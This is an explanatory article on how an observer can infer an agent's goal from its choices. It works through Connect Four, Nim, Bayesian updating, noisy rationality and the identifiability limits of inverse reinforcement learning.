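# Inferring an agent's goal from the strategy it chooses

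## What is needed to infer a goal from a strategy?

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to bring about from what it does. People do this all the time, mostly without noticing. When they see someone running towards a bus stop, they assume the person wants to catch the bus. Economists infer preferences from purchases. Machine learning researchers write programs that recover a numerical goal from recorded behaviour, a task they call inverse reinforcement learning. Games are convenient for studying goal inference because they have few outcomes and explicit rules. An observer who sees a player choose a winning strategy over a losing one tends to conclude that the player wanted to win. That conclusion depends on several things that the observer cannot see in the choice itself.

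In July 2011 a participant in an online discussion about whether minds really contain goals asked whether someone could deduce the aim of Connect Four by watching perfect players. In this game, two players take turns dropping coloured discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows, and the aim is to get four in a row. The watcher does not know what counts as winning, but sees enough games to map out which move the players make in each position. The participant did not know the answer, but thought it would matter either way. A successful method could be used to test people, animals and algorithms for hidden goals, while failure would mean that goals can stay hidden even in a simple game whose players are known to have a goal. Several people replied with methods, and others doubted that any would work if the players were imperfect.

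### Strategies, winning moves and payoffs

Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory. An agent, or player, is whoever or whatever makes the choices, and an observer is whoever tries to infer the agent's goal from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a strategy as a "program of play" that settles the player's response to anything the others might do. *Morphisms of open games* (2017) defines it formally as a map from every situation the player can distinguish to one of the actions available there. Machine-learning researchers call the same thing a policy. A strategy for Connect Four therefore specifies a move even for positions that never come up, while someone watching real games sees only the moves made in positions that do.

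A game tree shows every possible course of play, with a fork wherever a player has a choice. In Connect Four both players see every earlier move, so a computer can solve the tree by working backwards from its ends. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. If no move does that but some move leads to a drawn position, the position is drawn; otherwise it is lost. A winning move is one after which the player can still force a win, and a losing move is one after which the opponent can. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, did this for the full board, which has about 4.5 trillion positions, and stored the results in an 89.6-gigabyte table. Of the first player's seven opening moves, only the centre column wins; two others draw and four lose. With best play on both sides, the first player wins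 with the 41st disc.

The backward procedure must start from final positions already marked as wins, losses or draws. Those marks come from the rule about four in a row, and the tree of legal moves does not contain them. *Misere Connect Four is Solved* (Steele and Larremore, 2024) keeps the board and the way of moving but reverses the objective, so that a player must avoid connecting four. The second player wins this version under perfect play.

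Game theorists distinguish the structure of a game from the players' preferences over its outcomes. Bonanno (2015), in the textbook *Game Theory*, uses the term "game-frame" for a list of players, strategies and outcomes. It becomes a game only when one adds each player's ranking of the outcomes. *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition* (2024) makes the same distinction for trees, describing a tree with outcomes at its ends but no preferences as "not yet a game".

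In Bonanno's example, Sarah and Steven are on a television show where each secretly picks "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000; if only one steals, that player gets $100,000; if both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing never leaves Sarah with less money than splitting, but the argument that she should therefore steal assumes that she cares only about her own winnings. If she likes the even split best, and would rather Steven got the money than nobody, she does better to split whatever he does.

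Reversing the example gives a small case of goal inference. An observer who sees Sarah split, and trusts that she reasoned correctly, can rule out the greedy ranking unless she was certain that Steven would steal, because a greedy Sarah would then have nothing to gain either way.

A goal here is a payoff function (usually called a reward function in machine learning), which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For many purposes only the order of the numbers matters, so payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same goal as payoffs of 300, 2 and −50. Their sizes also matter when the agent faces risk or the observer allows for mistakes in the agent's choices.

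### Four things the observer has to supply

To infer a payoff function from a choice, the observer needs to know or assume the option set (what the agent could have done), the agent's beliefs about the consequences, a rationality assumption (how goal and beliefs together produce a choice), and prior odds on the candidate goals. For example, if a colleague walks up four floors instead of taking the lift, the obvious conclusion is that she wants the exercise, but that inference depends on all four.

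If the lift were out of order, she would have walked whatever her goal, so we couldn't infer her goal from her walking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that calling an action "chosen" implies only that an alternative was available, not that the agent deliberated. What counts as available depends on the context of the analysis. For example, a working lift with twenty people queuing for it may count as an option in one context but hardly in another.

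Suppose an office lift works but still has last week's "out of order" sign on its door. A worker who believes the sign may take the stairs because she wants to reach her desk as soon as possible. To infer her goal, an observer has to consider what she believes about the world, even if she is wrong. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) models the probability of an action as depending on both the agent's goal and the agent's belief about the state of the world, and the observer infers the two together. This makes the problem harder, because someone who wants exercise and thinks the lift works will take the stairs, and so will someone who wants speed and thinks it is broken.

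The inference also assumes that the agent is rational, which is easier to overlook. Economic rationality, as the Stanford entry defines it, requires an agent to rank outcomes, work out which actions lead to which outcomes, and choose the actions that lead to the outcome it most prefers. If the colleague has used the stairs every morning for ten years and no longer considers the lift, her climb is poor evidence of what she wants today. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* notes that people explain one another's behaviour as if it came from plans that maximise expected utility, even though humans routinely act from habit, reflex or instinct. If we assumed instead that she reliably did whatever served her goals worst, taking the stairs would suggest that she wanted to avoid exercise. The inference therefore depends on the function from goals to strategies, which some researchers call the planner.

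Prior odds are how likely the observer thought each goal was before she reached the stairs. Exercise was already the most likely goal if she is training for a mountain race. If she has complained all week about a sore knee, exercise was unlikely, and the observer should consider other explanations, such as that she is avoiding someone in the lift.

An observer can find support for a goal only if that goal is on its list of candidates. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) notes that exact inference requires simulating the agent's plans for every candidate goal, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates. It therefore uses the agent's behaviour to suggest candidates. In one of its tasks, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and seeing "i" on top of "n" suggests "pink" as a possible goal.

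### Bayes' rule for goals

Bayes' rule combines the four ingredients. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which models how people infer goals from situations described in words, uses it in this form:

P(goal | choice) ∝ P(choice | goal) × P(goal)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior probability of each candidate goal by the probability that an agent with that goal would have made the observed choice, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) applies this rule to characters in an animation. All the hypotheses start equally probable, and their probabilities change with each action a character takes. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* points out that even one action can be enough to change an observer's estimate of what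 a person wants or believes.

P(goal) is the prior. The other three ingredients, which are the agent's options, its beliefs and an assumption about how rationally it chooses, together determine P(choice | goal). Without a rationality assumption, P(choice | goal) is unspecified and Bayes' rule can't be applied.

When there are only two candidate goals, the observer can update the odds of the first goal against the second by multiplying them by the evidence ratio, also called the Bayes factor, which is P(choice | first goal) divided by P(choice | second goal). A ratio of 10 means the choice was ten times as probable under the first goal as under the second. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

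### Noisy rationality

The simplest way to fill in P(choice | goal) is to assume a perfect agent, who takes the best option with probability one. But then a single slip would rule out the true goal for good. Most of the literature on goal inference uses a softer assumption, noisy or Boltzmann rationality, under which better options are more probable but worse ones remain possible:

P(choice | goal) = exp(β × value of the choice) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

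An option's value is how well it serves the goal, given what the agent believes. The rationality parameter β is the inverse of the temperature. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), raising β from zero to infinity moves the agent from choosing completely at random to always choosing optimally. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) links β to "satisficing", or settling for good enough. Each value of β corresponds to one average shortfall from the best available reward, and a higher β means a smaller shortfall.

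In the stairs example, suppose the colleague wants either exercise or speed. If she wants exercise, the stairs have value 1 and the lift 0; if she wants speed, the values swap. Before seeing her climb, the observer thinks the probability that she wants exercise is one in five.

| β | P(stairs, if she wants exercise) | P(stairs, if she wants speed) | Evidence ratio | Probability of exercise after seeing her climb |
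|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 148 | 97% |

The observation is the same in every row. Only the assumed reliability of the agent differs, and it takes the observer from no change of mind to near certainty. The observer cannot tell from this one climb which row is correct. Doubling the payoffs would have exactly the same effect as doubling β, so an agent who cares twice as much looks just like an agent who chooses twice as carefully.

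*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) uses an argument that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959 to explain why the function relating value to choice is exponential. The argument assumes that better options are more probable, and that the odds of picking one option over another depend only on the difference between their values, regardless of what else is available. For three options a, b and c, the odds of a over b multiplied by the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c. Since the value differences add while the odds multiply, the function that turns differences into odds must turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do this are exponentials. The argument needs at least three options, because with two, any increasing function of the difference would satisfy the assumptions.

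Its weak point is the phrase "whatever else is on offer", which Pitis accepts only where the options are independent. *LESS is More* (2020) discusses the standard counterexample, in which a duplicate of an existing option distorts all the probabilities. If a second, identical lift is added next to the first, then at β = 2 the evidence ratio for exercise rises from 7.4 to 12.4, and the observer's final probability of exercise rises from 65% to 76%, although the colleague has no new way of getting upstairs. The observer therefore has to decide what counts as one option before applying the formula.

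The formula also covers only random errors. Someone who always underestimates how long the stairs take makes a systematic error, which no value of β describes properly.

### Why it matters that the player could have lost

A choice is evidence for a goal only if agents with other goals would probably have chosen differently. For example, if every legal move in a Connect Four position wins, a player who wants to win and a player who doesn't care may well make the same move, so seeing it doesn't help an observer tell which player made it.

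The opening move is more informative, because playing any of the seven columns except the centre gives up the win. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and β is 2, a player who wants to win opens in the centre with probability 0.74. An indifferent player does so with probability 1/7, or about 0.14. The evidence ratio is therefore about 5, which is fairly strong for a single move.

A player who wants to lose is harder to detect. Against an opponent who is trying to win, such a player can open in the centre and still lose later, so all openings are equally good and the probability of choosing the centre is again about 0.14. The goal is easier to infer when the player is running out of chances to lose. Suppose the player can complete a line of four now, and each of the other six moves lets the opponent complete one on the next turn. With the same values and the same β, a player who wants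 to win completes the line with probability 0.90, and a player who wants to lose does so with probability 0.003. Completing the line therefore gives an evidence ratio of about 300 in favour of wanting to win.

A complete strategy specifies what the player would do in every position, so an observer who could read it would not need to see those positions arise. An observer of actual play depends on the opponent to bring about the positions that would reveal the player's goal. A goal is identifiable if unlimited observation would single it out, given the assumptions made. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) proves that a strategically useful reward can fail to be identifiable when the observer watches only one fixed pair of strategies play each other.

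## Can an observer work out what counts as winning by watching the game?

Participants in the 2011 discussion of Connect Four suggested two ways to find out what counts as winning. An observer can test candidate goals against the players' moves, but must assume that the players are fairly good. Or the observer can study how games end, which works even if the players play very badly but doesn't show who has won.

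### Testing candidate goals against the moves

The first reply proposed testing possible goals, from the simplest to the most complex, to see which would generate the game tree the observer had mapped out. For each candidate, the observer solves the game as if it were the real objective and compares the winning moves with the players' actual moves. "Get three in a row" would fail this test because good players often pass up a line of three to block their opponent.

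The person who had asked the question concluded that an observer could deduce a goal, but not easily. Böck needed 47 hours on a single processor core to solve the standard game, so testing 10,000 candidate goals at that speed would take more than fifty years. Faster methods exist for ordinary Connect Four. In *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four*, Allis (1988) combined a search with nine strategic rules, each of which he had proved correct, to prove that the first player wins. But an observer testing a different goal would first need to find and prove rules for it. Another participant suggested saving work by testing goals similar to any candidate that fits fairly well. If "three in a row" explains many of the moves, the observer could try other numbers in a row, or other shapes.

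The order of the search matters because several candidates may pass. "Get four in a row, except on the first of January" predicts the same moves as the real rule on every other day of the year, and only a preference for simplicity rules it out. A more realistic rival is the goal of winning quickly. Böck's software can also find the move that wins fastest, and a player who always makes that move might want to win or might want to win quickly. If a position has three winning moves and one is fastest, a perfect player who cares only about winning picks it with probability 1/3, while one who wants a quick win always picks it. If the player picks the fastest move in five such positions, the evidence favours wanting a quick win by a factor of 3⁵, or 243.

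Another objection is that the method assumes optimal play, which people manage only in games about as simple as noughts and crosses. Assuming noisy rationality instead partly solves this, because it allows for mistakes. But the observer then has to guess how often players make them, and still has to solve the game for each candidate goal.

### Ending conditions and winning conditions

Another participant recommended looking for what the final positions have in common. In Connect Four, unless the board fills up first, the last move always makes a line of four and no earlier move does. An observer could discover this by watching people move at random. The participant left readers to work out whether the line wins or loses the game.

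Working out what counts as winning is the harder part of the problem. An ending condition says when play stops, and a winning condition says who has won when it does. The reversed Connect Four that Steele and Larremore solved ends in the same way as the ordinary game, but the player who completes a line loses. The second player can win by always dropping a disc on top of the first player's last one. The first player then gets only odd-numbered rows, counting from the bottom, and the second player only even-numbered ones, so neither can make a vertical or diagonal line. The first player can delay losing by avoiding the centre column, but after 36 discs the other six columns are full, and the 37th disc has to go in the centre, where it completes a line along the bottom row.

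Perfect play in ordinary Connect Four also ends with the first player completing a line on a nearly full board, but there the first player wins.

One participant suggested assuming that players move into a final position only if it wins for them, but admitted that this isn't always true. The 37th disc is a counterexample, since the first player completes the line only because no other column is open. Another participant pointed out that in Jenga, where players pull blocks from a wooden tower and whoever topples it loses, the aim is to avoid ending the game. An observer could work this out because anyone can knock the tower over on the first turn and nobody does. This is a good inference, but it relies on what players chose when they had an alternative, so it needs a rationality assumption after all. The corresponding evidence in Connect Four would be whether a player completes a line when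 other moves are available.

People who know board games would usually skip this reasoning and assume that the line wins. As a participant noted, the conventions of recreational games leave few possible victory conditions. An observer should include those conventions in the prior odds, but they can be hard to set aside. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) gave AI models finished boards from several games, stated either the usual rule or its reverse, and asked who had won. On small Connect Four boards presented as text, the models were right 65% of the time under the usual rule and 57% under the reversed one, where guessing would give 50%. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 95% under the usual rules and 90% under the reversed ones across the games. The models did worse with the reversed rule even though the question stated it, so an observer who has to infer the rule should be wary of relying on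 convention.

### Nim, where both versions end the same way

In Nim, an observer cannot tell who won from the final position. Players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and the game ends when the table is empty. Whoever takes the last counter wins in normal play and loses in the version called misère.

Bouton (1901), in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*, gave a winning strategy for each version. For normal play, the player writes the size of each heap in binary, as a sum of units, twos, fours and so on. A position is safe to leave for the opponent if every column contains an even number of ones. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are not safe:

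| Heap | Fours | Twos | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Only the twos column has an odd number of 1s. The player to move can make it even by cutting the heap of 3 to 1, which leaves the other columns unchanged. The other heaps have a 0 in the twos column, so changing it to a 1 would mean growing a heap to 6 or 7, and players can only shrink heaps.

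A player who leaves a safe position can keep doing so. The opponent has to change exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and Bouton proved that the player can always reduce some heap to make every column even again. The heaps keep shrinking and the empty table is also safe, so this player eventually takes the last counter.

The misère strategy matches the normal one until near the end, when the normal strategy would leave only heaps of one. The player then leaves an odd number of these heaps instead of an even number. From then on, the players take turns removing one heap, and the opponent takes the last.

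### What each move in Nim tells the observer

Suppose an observer knows the legal moves in Nim but not whether taking the last object wins or loses. The player faces heaps of 3, 4 and 5 and has 12 legal moves. Reducing the heap of 3 to 1 is the only winning move under either rule. A perfect player makes that move with probability 1 and a random mover with probability 1/12, so seeing it favours a perfect player over a random mover by 12 to 1. The move doesn't help the observer tell which rule applies, because a perfect player would make it under both.

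The opponent now faces 1, 4 and 5 and cuts the 5 to 1, leaving 1, 1 and 4. The player has six legal moves. Only one wins in each version, and it is a different move in each. In normal play the player should take all four counters from the big heap, leaving two heaps of one, so that the opponent takes the first and the player takes the last. In misère play the player should take three, leaving three heaps of one, so that the opponent has to take the last counter.

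Suppose players of both versions make the right move nine times out of ten here, and otherwise pick evenly among the other five. Each wrong move then has probability 0.02. Taking four is therefore 45 times as likely in normal play as in misère (0.9/0.02), and taking three would favour misère by the same factor. The other four moves are mistakes in both versions, so any of them would leave the odds unchanged.

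The next table adds a random mover as a third hypothesis and applies the same one-in-ten error rate to the player's first move. The observer initially considers all three hypotheses equally likely.

| Hypothesis | P(cuts 3 to 1) | P(takes four) | Probability after the first move | Probability after both moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to take the last counter | 0.9 | 0.9 | 48% | 96% |
| Wants to avoid taking it | 0.9 | 0.02 | 48% | 2% |
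| Moves at random | 1/12 | 1/6 | 4% | 2% |

The observer needs little more than the first move to conclude that the player has a goal, and can tell what that goal is from the second.

The ratio of 45 depends on the assumed error rate. It falls to 5 if the player errs half the time and rises to 495 if the player errs one time in a hundred. The ratio also depends on mistakes being evenly spread. Someone who meant to play misère but had memorised the strategy for normal play would take four almost every time, and the observer would draw the wrong conclusion with great confidence.

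Watching a longer game wouldn't necessarily help. The two strategies differ only when exactly one heap contains more than one counter. Such a position is never safe, because no other heap has a 1 in the column of the big heap's leftmost binary digit. A player following Bouton's strategy therefore never leaves one, but the opponent eventually has to. The player then cuts the big heap to either one counter or none, and neither player has a real choice after that. So if a perfect player wins a game that began with at least one heap of two or more, exactly one of that player's moves distinguishes the two versions, however long the game is.

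The observer's prior odds also matter, and they may not favour normal play. Bouton thought the misère version was more widely known, and Plambeck, a mathematician who works on misère games, quotes a later book in support. An observer who starts at 2 to 1 in favour of misère and sees the player take four ends up at 22.5 to 1 in favour of normal play.

The observer has learned only that the player wanted to take the last counter. Whether this counts as wanting to win depends on the rules. Someone trying to lose at normal Nim makes the same choices as someone trying to win at misère, so an observer who doesn't know the rules can't tell deliberate losing at one version from ordinary play of the other. Both players prefer the opponent to take the last counter, so their payoffs over outcomes don't distinguish them either.

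### Positions where the choice reveals nothing

The opponent's move from 1, 4 and 5 was no evidence that the opponent wanted to win. All ten legal moves lose against a perfect player in both versions, so someone who wanted to win had no reason to prefer any of them. The move could be evidence only if the opponent expected mistakes and picked the move that was hardest to answer.

Few games begin in such a position. Three heaps of different sizes between 1 and 15 give 455 possible starting positions. Bouton lists 35 of them as safe to leave, so the second player can force a win from those. In the other 420, the first player has at least one winning move.

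The opposite case is three heaps of one in normal play. The player takes any of the three counters, the opponent takes another, and the player takes the last. Every move wins, so neither the move nor the victory is evidence of the player's goal.

Nim is an unusually easy case because the observer can readily work out what a good player of either version would do. *Misère Quotients for Impartial Games* (Plambeck and Siegel, 2008) explains that misère games tend to be far more complicated than their normal counterparts, and that many remained unsolved despite attempts to solve them. If nobody knows which moves win under the reversed rule, the observer can't say how probable the player's moves are under it. To compare the two goals, the observer then has to approximate good play or use positions close enough to the end to solve by hand.

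### Programs that learn the winning condition

Computer scientists have written programs that learn the rules of a game from examples of play, but they usually tell these programs who won.

In *Learning Games from Videos Guided by Descriptive Complexity* (2012), Kaiser taught a program Connect Four from 25 short videos. Four showed wins by the first player, four showed wins by the second, 13 showed unfinished or drawn games, and four showed illegal moves. The program turned each video into a series of board positions. Its only built-in knowledge was how to tell the pieces apart and which squares were neighbours in a row, column or diagonal.

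To learn what counts as a win for yellow, the program looked for a logical formula that was true of every position in which yellow had won and false of every position in which yellow hadn't. It tried simple formulas before complex ones, much as the first reply in the 2011 discussion had recommended. In one example, four winning positions and four others were enough. The formula it found is true when one can get from one yellow disc to another in three steps along a row, column or diagonal, stepping only on yellow discs. The learning took 98 seconds on a laptop.

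Kaiser's program succeeded without assuming anything about how well the people in the videos played or what they were trying to do, because Kaiser had already sorted the videos by winner. If he had swapped the two sets of won games, the same procedure would have found that yellow wins when red gets four in a row, which is the rule of the reversed game. An observer who sees only the moves has to rely on an assumption that the players are rational instead of on these labels. A participant in the 2011 discussion had described a similar project, in which a program learned a fighting game from records of human play. Its makers hadn't specified the goal, but they had indicated when someone had won and who it was.

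*Teach Me What You Want to Play* (Ayub and Wagner, 2020) describes a robot that learns what counts as winning by asking a person. The person first demonstrates a way to win Connect Four, such as putting four discs in one column. The robot then alters the example and asks whether it is still a win. The person answers "no" if one of the four discs has moved to another column, but "yes" if all four have moved to the next column. In the experiments, the robot could ask at most 15 questions about each kind of line. The answers also let it learn variants of the game, which an observer who relied on convention would find difficult.

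*Inductive general game playing* (Cropper, Evans and Law, 2019) treats when a game ends and how it is scored as separate learning tasks. It presents 50 games for testing programs that learn rules from examples. For each game, a program has to learn which moves are legal, how a move changes the position, when the game is over, and what score each player gets. The best program tested learned only 40% of the tasks perfectly, even though the programs saw examples of the correct scores. Part of the difficulty is that they have to build concepts such as "row" and "diagonal" from individual squares. The standard scoring rules for Connect Four contain 72 conditions, but would need more than 400 without such concepts.

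If a program already knows the scores, whether the players were trying to win shouldn't matter much for learning the winning condition. *Inducing game rules from varying quality game play* (Flynn, 2020) compared learning from random games with learning from games played by Sancho, a program that had won an international competition for playing unfamiliar games. Some games were easier to learn from skilled play and others from random play, but Flynn found no statistically significant overall trend. The learners received a number for how far each player had achieved the goal in every position. They didn't need to treat the moves as evidence of what the players wanted, so the result doesn't show that skill would be irrelevant to an observer without those numbers. Skill also affected which positions came up. Random games often hit a length limit before anyone reached the goal, and some rules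 never came into play.

Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn (2026), in *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics*, gave language models ten-frame records of simple video games, shown as grids of characters, and asked them to reconstruct the rules. In one condition, the researchers supplied part of the rules but removed the sections on what happens when objects meet and on how players win or lose. The models did better when they first wrote a diagram of causes and effects. In blind comparisons, other language models chose the resulting rules over those written directly in up to 81% of cases. These comparisons judged the rules as a whole, so they don't measure how often a model got the winning condition right. A ten-frame record may also end before anybody wins, and the model then has to infer the winning condition from similar games.

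### When a win proves that the winner's moves were good

Muggleton and Hocquette proved that an observer who does know the result of a game can conclude that the winner played well if the opponent was perfect. They needed this proof for MIGO, a program that learns to play noughts and crosses and a small pawn game called Hexapawn. MIGO can recognise a won position from the start, so it doesn't have to infer the goal. It has to work out which of its moves deserve the credit when it wins.

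The proof considers the result the learner would get from each position if both sides played perfectly from there on. The learner's own moves can't improve this result, because it already assumes the learner plays perfectly, and a perfect opponent never makes a mistake that would improve it. So the result can only stay the same or get worse as the game goes on. If the learner wins, every earlier position must also have been winning, so each of the learner's moves must have preserved the win.

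A perfect opponent can always force at least a draw from an empty noughts-and-crosses board, so the learner would never win or collect examples of winning moves. Muggleton and Hocquette therefore started each game after each side had made one move. They used 12 starting positions, counting rotations and reflections as the same. The learner could win from seven of these and draw from five.

The proof fails if the opponent is weak, because the opponent's mistakes can turn a lost position back into a won one. Suppose a player at normal Nim faces heaps of 3, 4 and 5 and takes the whole heap of 5. This move loses against a perfect opponent, who would cut the 4 to 3 and then copy each of the player's moves in the other heap. A weak opponent might instead take all four counters, after which the player takes the remaining three and wins. An observer who assumed that all the winner's moves were good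 would mistake the blunder for a winning move, and could then misjudge the player's goal in other games.

Even against a perfect opponent, a win is evidence about the player only if the player could have made a mistake. At normal play, a random mover starting from three heaps of one beats a perfect opponent every time. In the game that went from 3, 4, 5 to 1, 1, 4, a random mover would have had a 1 in 72 chance (1/12 × 1/6) of finding both moves needed to win.

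## If the player is rational, how much of the goal can be recovered?

Suppose an observer knows a player's whole strategy, including the moves for positions that never come up, and knows that the player makes no mistakes. That is much more than anyone learns from watching a game of Nim, but it still doesn't single out one goal, because many different goals would lead a perfect player to the same strategy. Some of the differences between those goals are harmless, but others that don't show while the observer is watching lead to wrong predictions when circumstances change.

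### Three fields with the same problem

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the program searches for a strategy that maximises reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. According to the discussion site LessWrong, the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, partly because humans and animals have no reward function that anyone can see directly.

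Inverse game theory extends the problem to several players. In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) assume that the players are in equilibrium and look for payoffs that would make this true. In equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

Economists had been working on the problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. In 1987 John Rust extended a standard model of one-off choices to sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and shows that they independently developed very similar mathematics, including the noisy-rationality formula. Economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to a new policy. Gillingham and colleagues, for example, used Danish car owners' behaviour under very high taxes on new cars to estimate their preferences,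 then used the estimates to predict the effects of lower taxes. Machine learning researchers more often want a reward function to train a program with. Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, then used the result to recommend better routes.

The two fields also explain the noise differently. In the economists' model, the agent always takes the best option, but sometimes for temporary reasons the observer can't see, such as a heavy bag that makes someone who usually prefers the stairs take the lift. Machine learning researchers usually put the randomness into the agent's strategy, and some of them treat it as error. Both accounts give the same choice probabilities. So if a player passes up a win one time in ten, an observer can't tell from that frequency whether the player was careless or had a reason.

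### Why a player who wants nothing always fits

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given strategy optimal. In the simplest version, the agent collects a reward R(s) whenever it is in situation s. V(s) is the total reward it can expect from s onwards if it keeps to the strategy, where each further step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1. The strategy is optimal if and only if this holds in every situation and for every alternative action:

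expected V after the strategy's action ≥ expected V after the alternative

Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* give a short proof. An optimal action maximises R(s) plus γ times the expected V of the next situation. The agent collects R(s) whatever it does next, so R(s) drops out of the comparison, and so does γ.

V depends on R too. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one under the strategy, and Pₐ the same table for the alternative action. Then V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, and the condition becomes:

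(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

If the observer knows how actions lead from one situation to another, the reward function R is the only unknown. The condition is then a list of linear inequalities in R, and every R that satisfies all of them is a possible goal.

Setting every reward to zero turns each inequality into 0 ≥ 0, which is true whatever the agent did. Giving every situation the same reward has the same effect. In both cases, the agent doesn't care what happens, so any behaviour is optimal for it.

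Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that fits the observed strategy and makes it beat the alternatives by a wide margin. This excludes the all-zero goal, but the preference for wide margins comes from the observer, not from the agent's behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Ramachandran and Amir that using this rule is equivalent to assuming a particular prior, which favours agents who care about only a few things.

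The all-zero goal is less of a problem for an observer who uses Bayes' rule. Ng and Russell's condition tests only whether an agent with a given goal could have chosen the strategy, whereas Bayes' rule takes account of how probable that choice was. This is how the observer of Nim could almost rule out a random mover. The argument assumes that indifferent players choose at random. If an indifferent player had memorised Bouton's strategy and played it out of habit, the observer could not distinguish them from someone trying to win.

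### Changing the numbers without changing the behaviour

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number never changes which strategy is best, and neither does adding the same number to every outcome. An observer can therefore safely treat payoffs that differ only in these ways as the same goal. The number has to be added to each outcome as a whole, because an extra point for every move would give the player a reason to prolong a game whose length can vary.

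In a game without chance, such as Connect Four, a perfect player facing a perfect opponent reveals at most the order in which it ranks winning, drawing and losing. Its moves show whether it prefers a draw to a loss only in positions where it can no longer force a win but can still choose between a draw and a loss.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified another change that leaves the best strategy alone. It is called potential shaping, and it moves reward between earlier and later steps. One assigns any number Φ, the potential, to each situation, and then alters the reward for each step:

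new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Suppose Ann and Ben each come to a fork in a park. The left path leads to a lake and the right path to a café. Ann cares where she spends the afternoon, while Ben cares only which way he turns.

| Step | Ann's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 0 | 6 |
| Turning right | 0 | 4 |
| Afternoon at the lake | 6 | 0 |
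| Afternoon at the café | 4 | 0 |
| Total for going left | 6 | 6 |
| Total for going right | 4 | 4 |

Ben's rewards are Ann's after shaping with a potential of 6 at the lake, 4 at the café and 0 everywhere else. We set γ to 1 because the walk is short. The totals match because shaping adds each potential when the walker arrives somewhere and subtracts it when the walker leaves. Both walkers go left, and if they are noisily rational with the same β, they take the wrong path equally often, since left is better by 2 for both of them.

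Now suppose the park's managers reroute the paths so that the left one leads to the café. Ann turns right and Ben still turns left. An observer who had watched Ann all summer and attributed Ben's reward function to her would have predicted every one of her walks correctly until the paths changed.

This is consistent with the 1999 result, which holds in every environment but covers a bonus for where the walker actually arrives. That bonus would have moved to the right-hand path along with the lake, while Ben's reward stays attached to the left turn. Rawat and Rust show that this happens whenever an observer writes the shaped reward as a function of the situation and the action. In their example, designers infer a self-driving car's reward from city driving. If the designers haven't separated what drivers want from how city traffic behaves, the car may do well in the city and fail on country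 roads.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other change can make the best strategy worse in some environment. An observer who knows the particular environment faces more ambiguity, because a change that would matter elsewhere may make no difference there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the changes that preserve the optimal strategies.

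One way to exclude Ben is to assume that rewards depend only on where the agent is. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Fu, Luo and Levine that, under this assumption and when the outcome of each action is certain, their method can recover the reward up to a constant. Fu and colleagues also disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The robot learned to crawl with a reward from their method, but failed completely with an earlier method that didn't separate the reward from the environment. Analysts of board games make a similar assumption when they attach payoffs only to final outcomes. This is usually reasonable, but it would mislead them about a player who also cares about how the game is played, such as a chess player who loves sacrificing the queen.

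### What mistakes reveal

A perfect walker who slightly prefers the lake goes there every time, and so does one who can't stand the café. A noisily rational walker gives more away. For any two options, the noisy-rationality formula implies:

natural logarithm of the odds = value gap ÷ temperature

At a temperature of 1, a walker who chooses the lake three times as often as the café values it about 1.1 more, because the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. One who chooses it nine times as often values it about 2.2 more. Occasional mistakes therefore let an observer infer how much more the walker values one place than the other, as well as which one the walker prefers, provided that serious mistakes are rarer than trivial ones.

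A noisy agent's behaviour can also rule out the all-zero goal. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a constant reward fits any behaviour if the agent is assumed to be optimal, but not if it is assumed to be noisy. A noisy agent with nothing to gain would choose all its options equally often, so any lasting preference rules that goal out.

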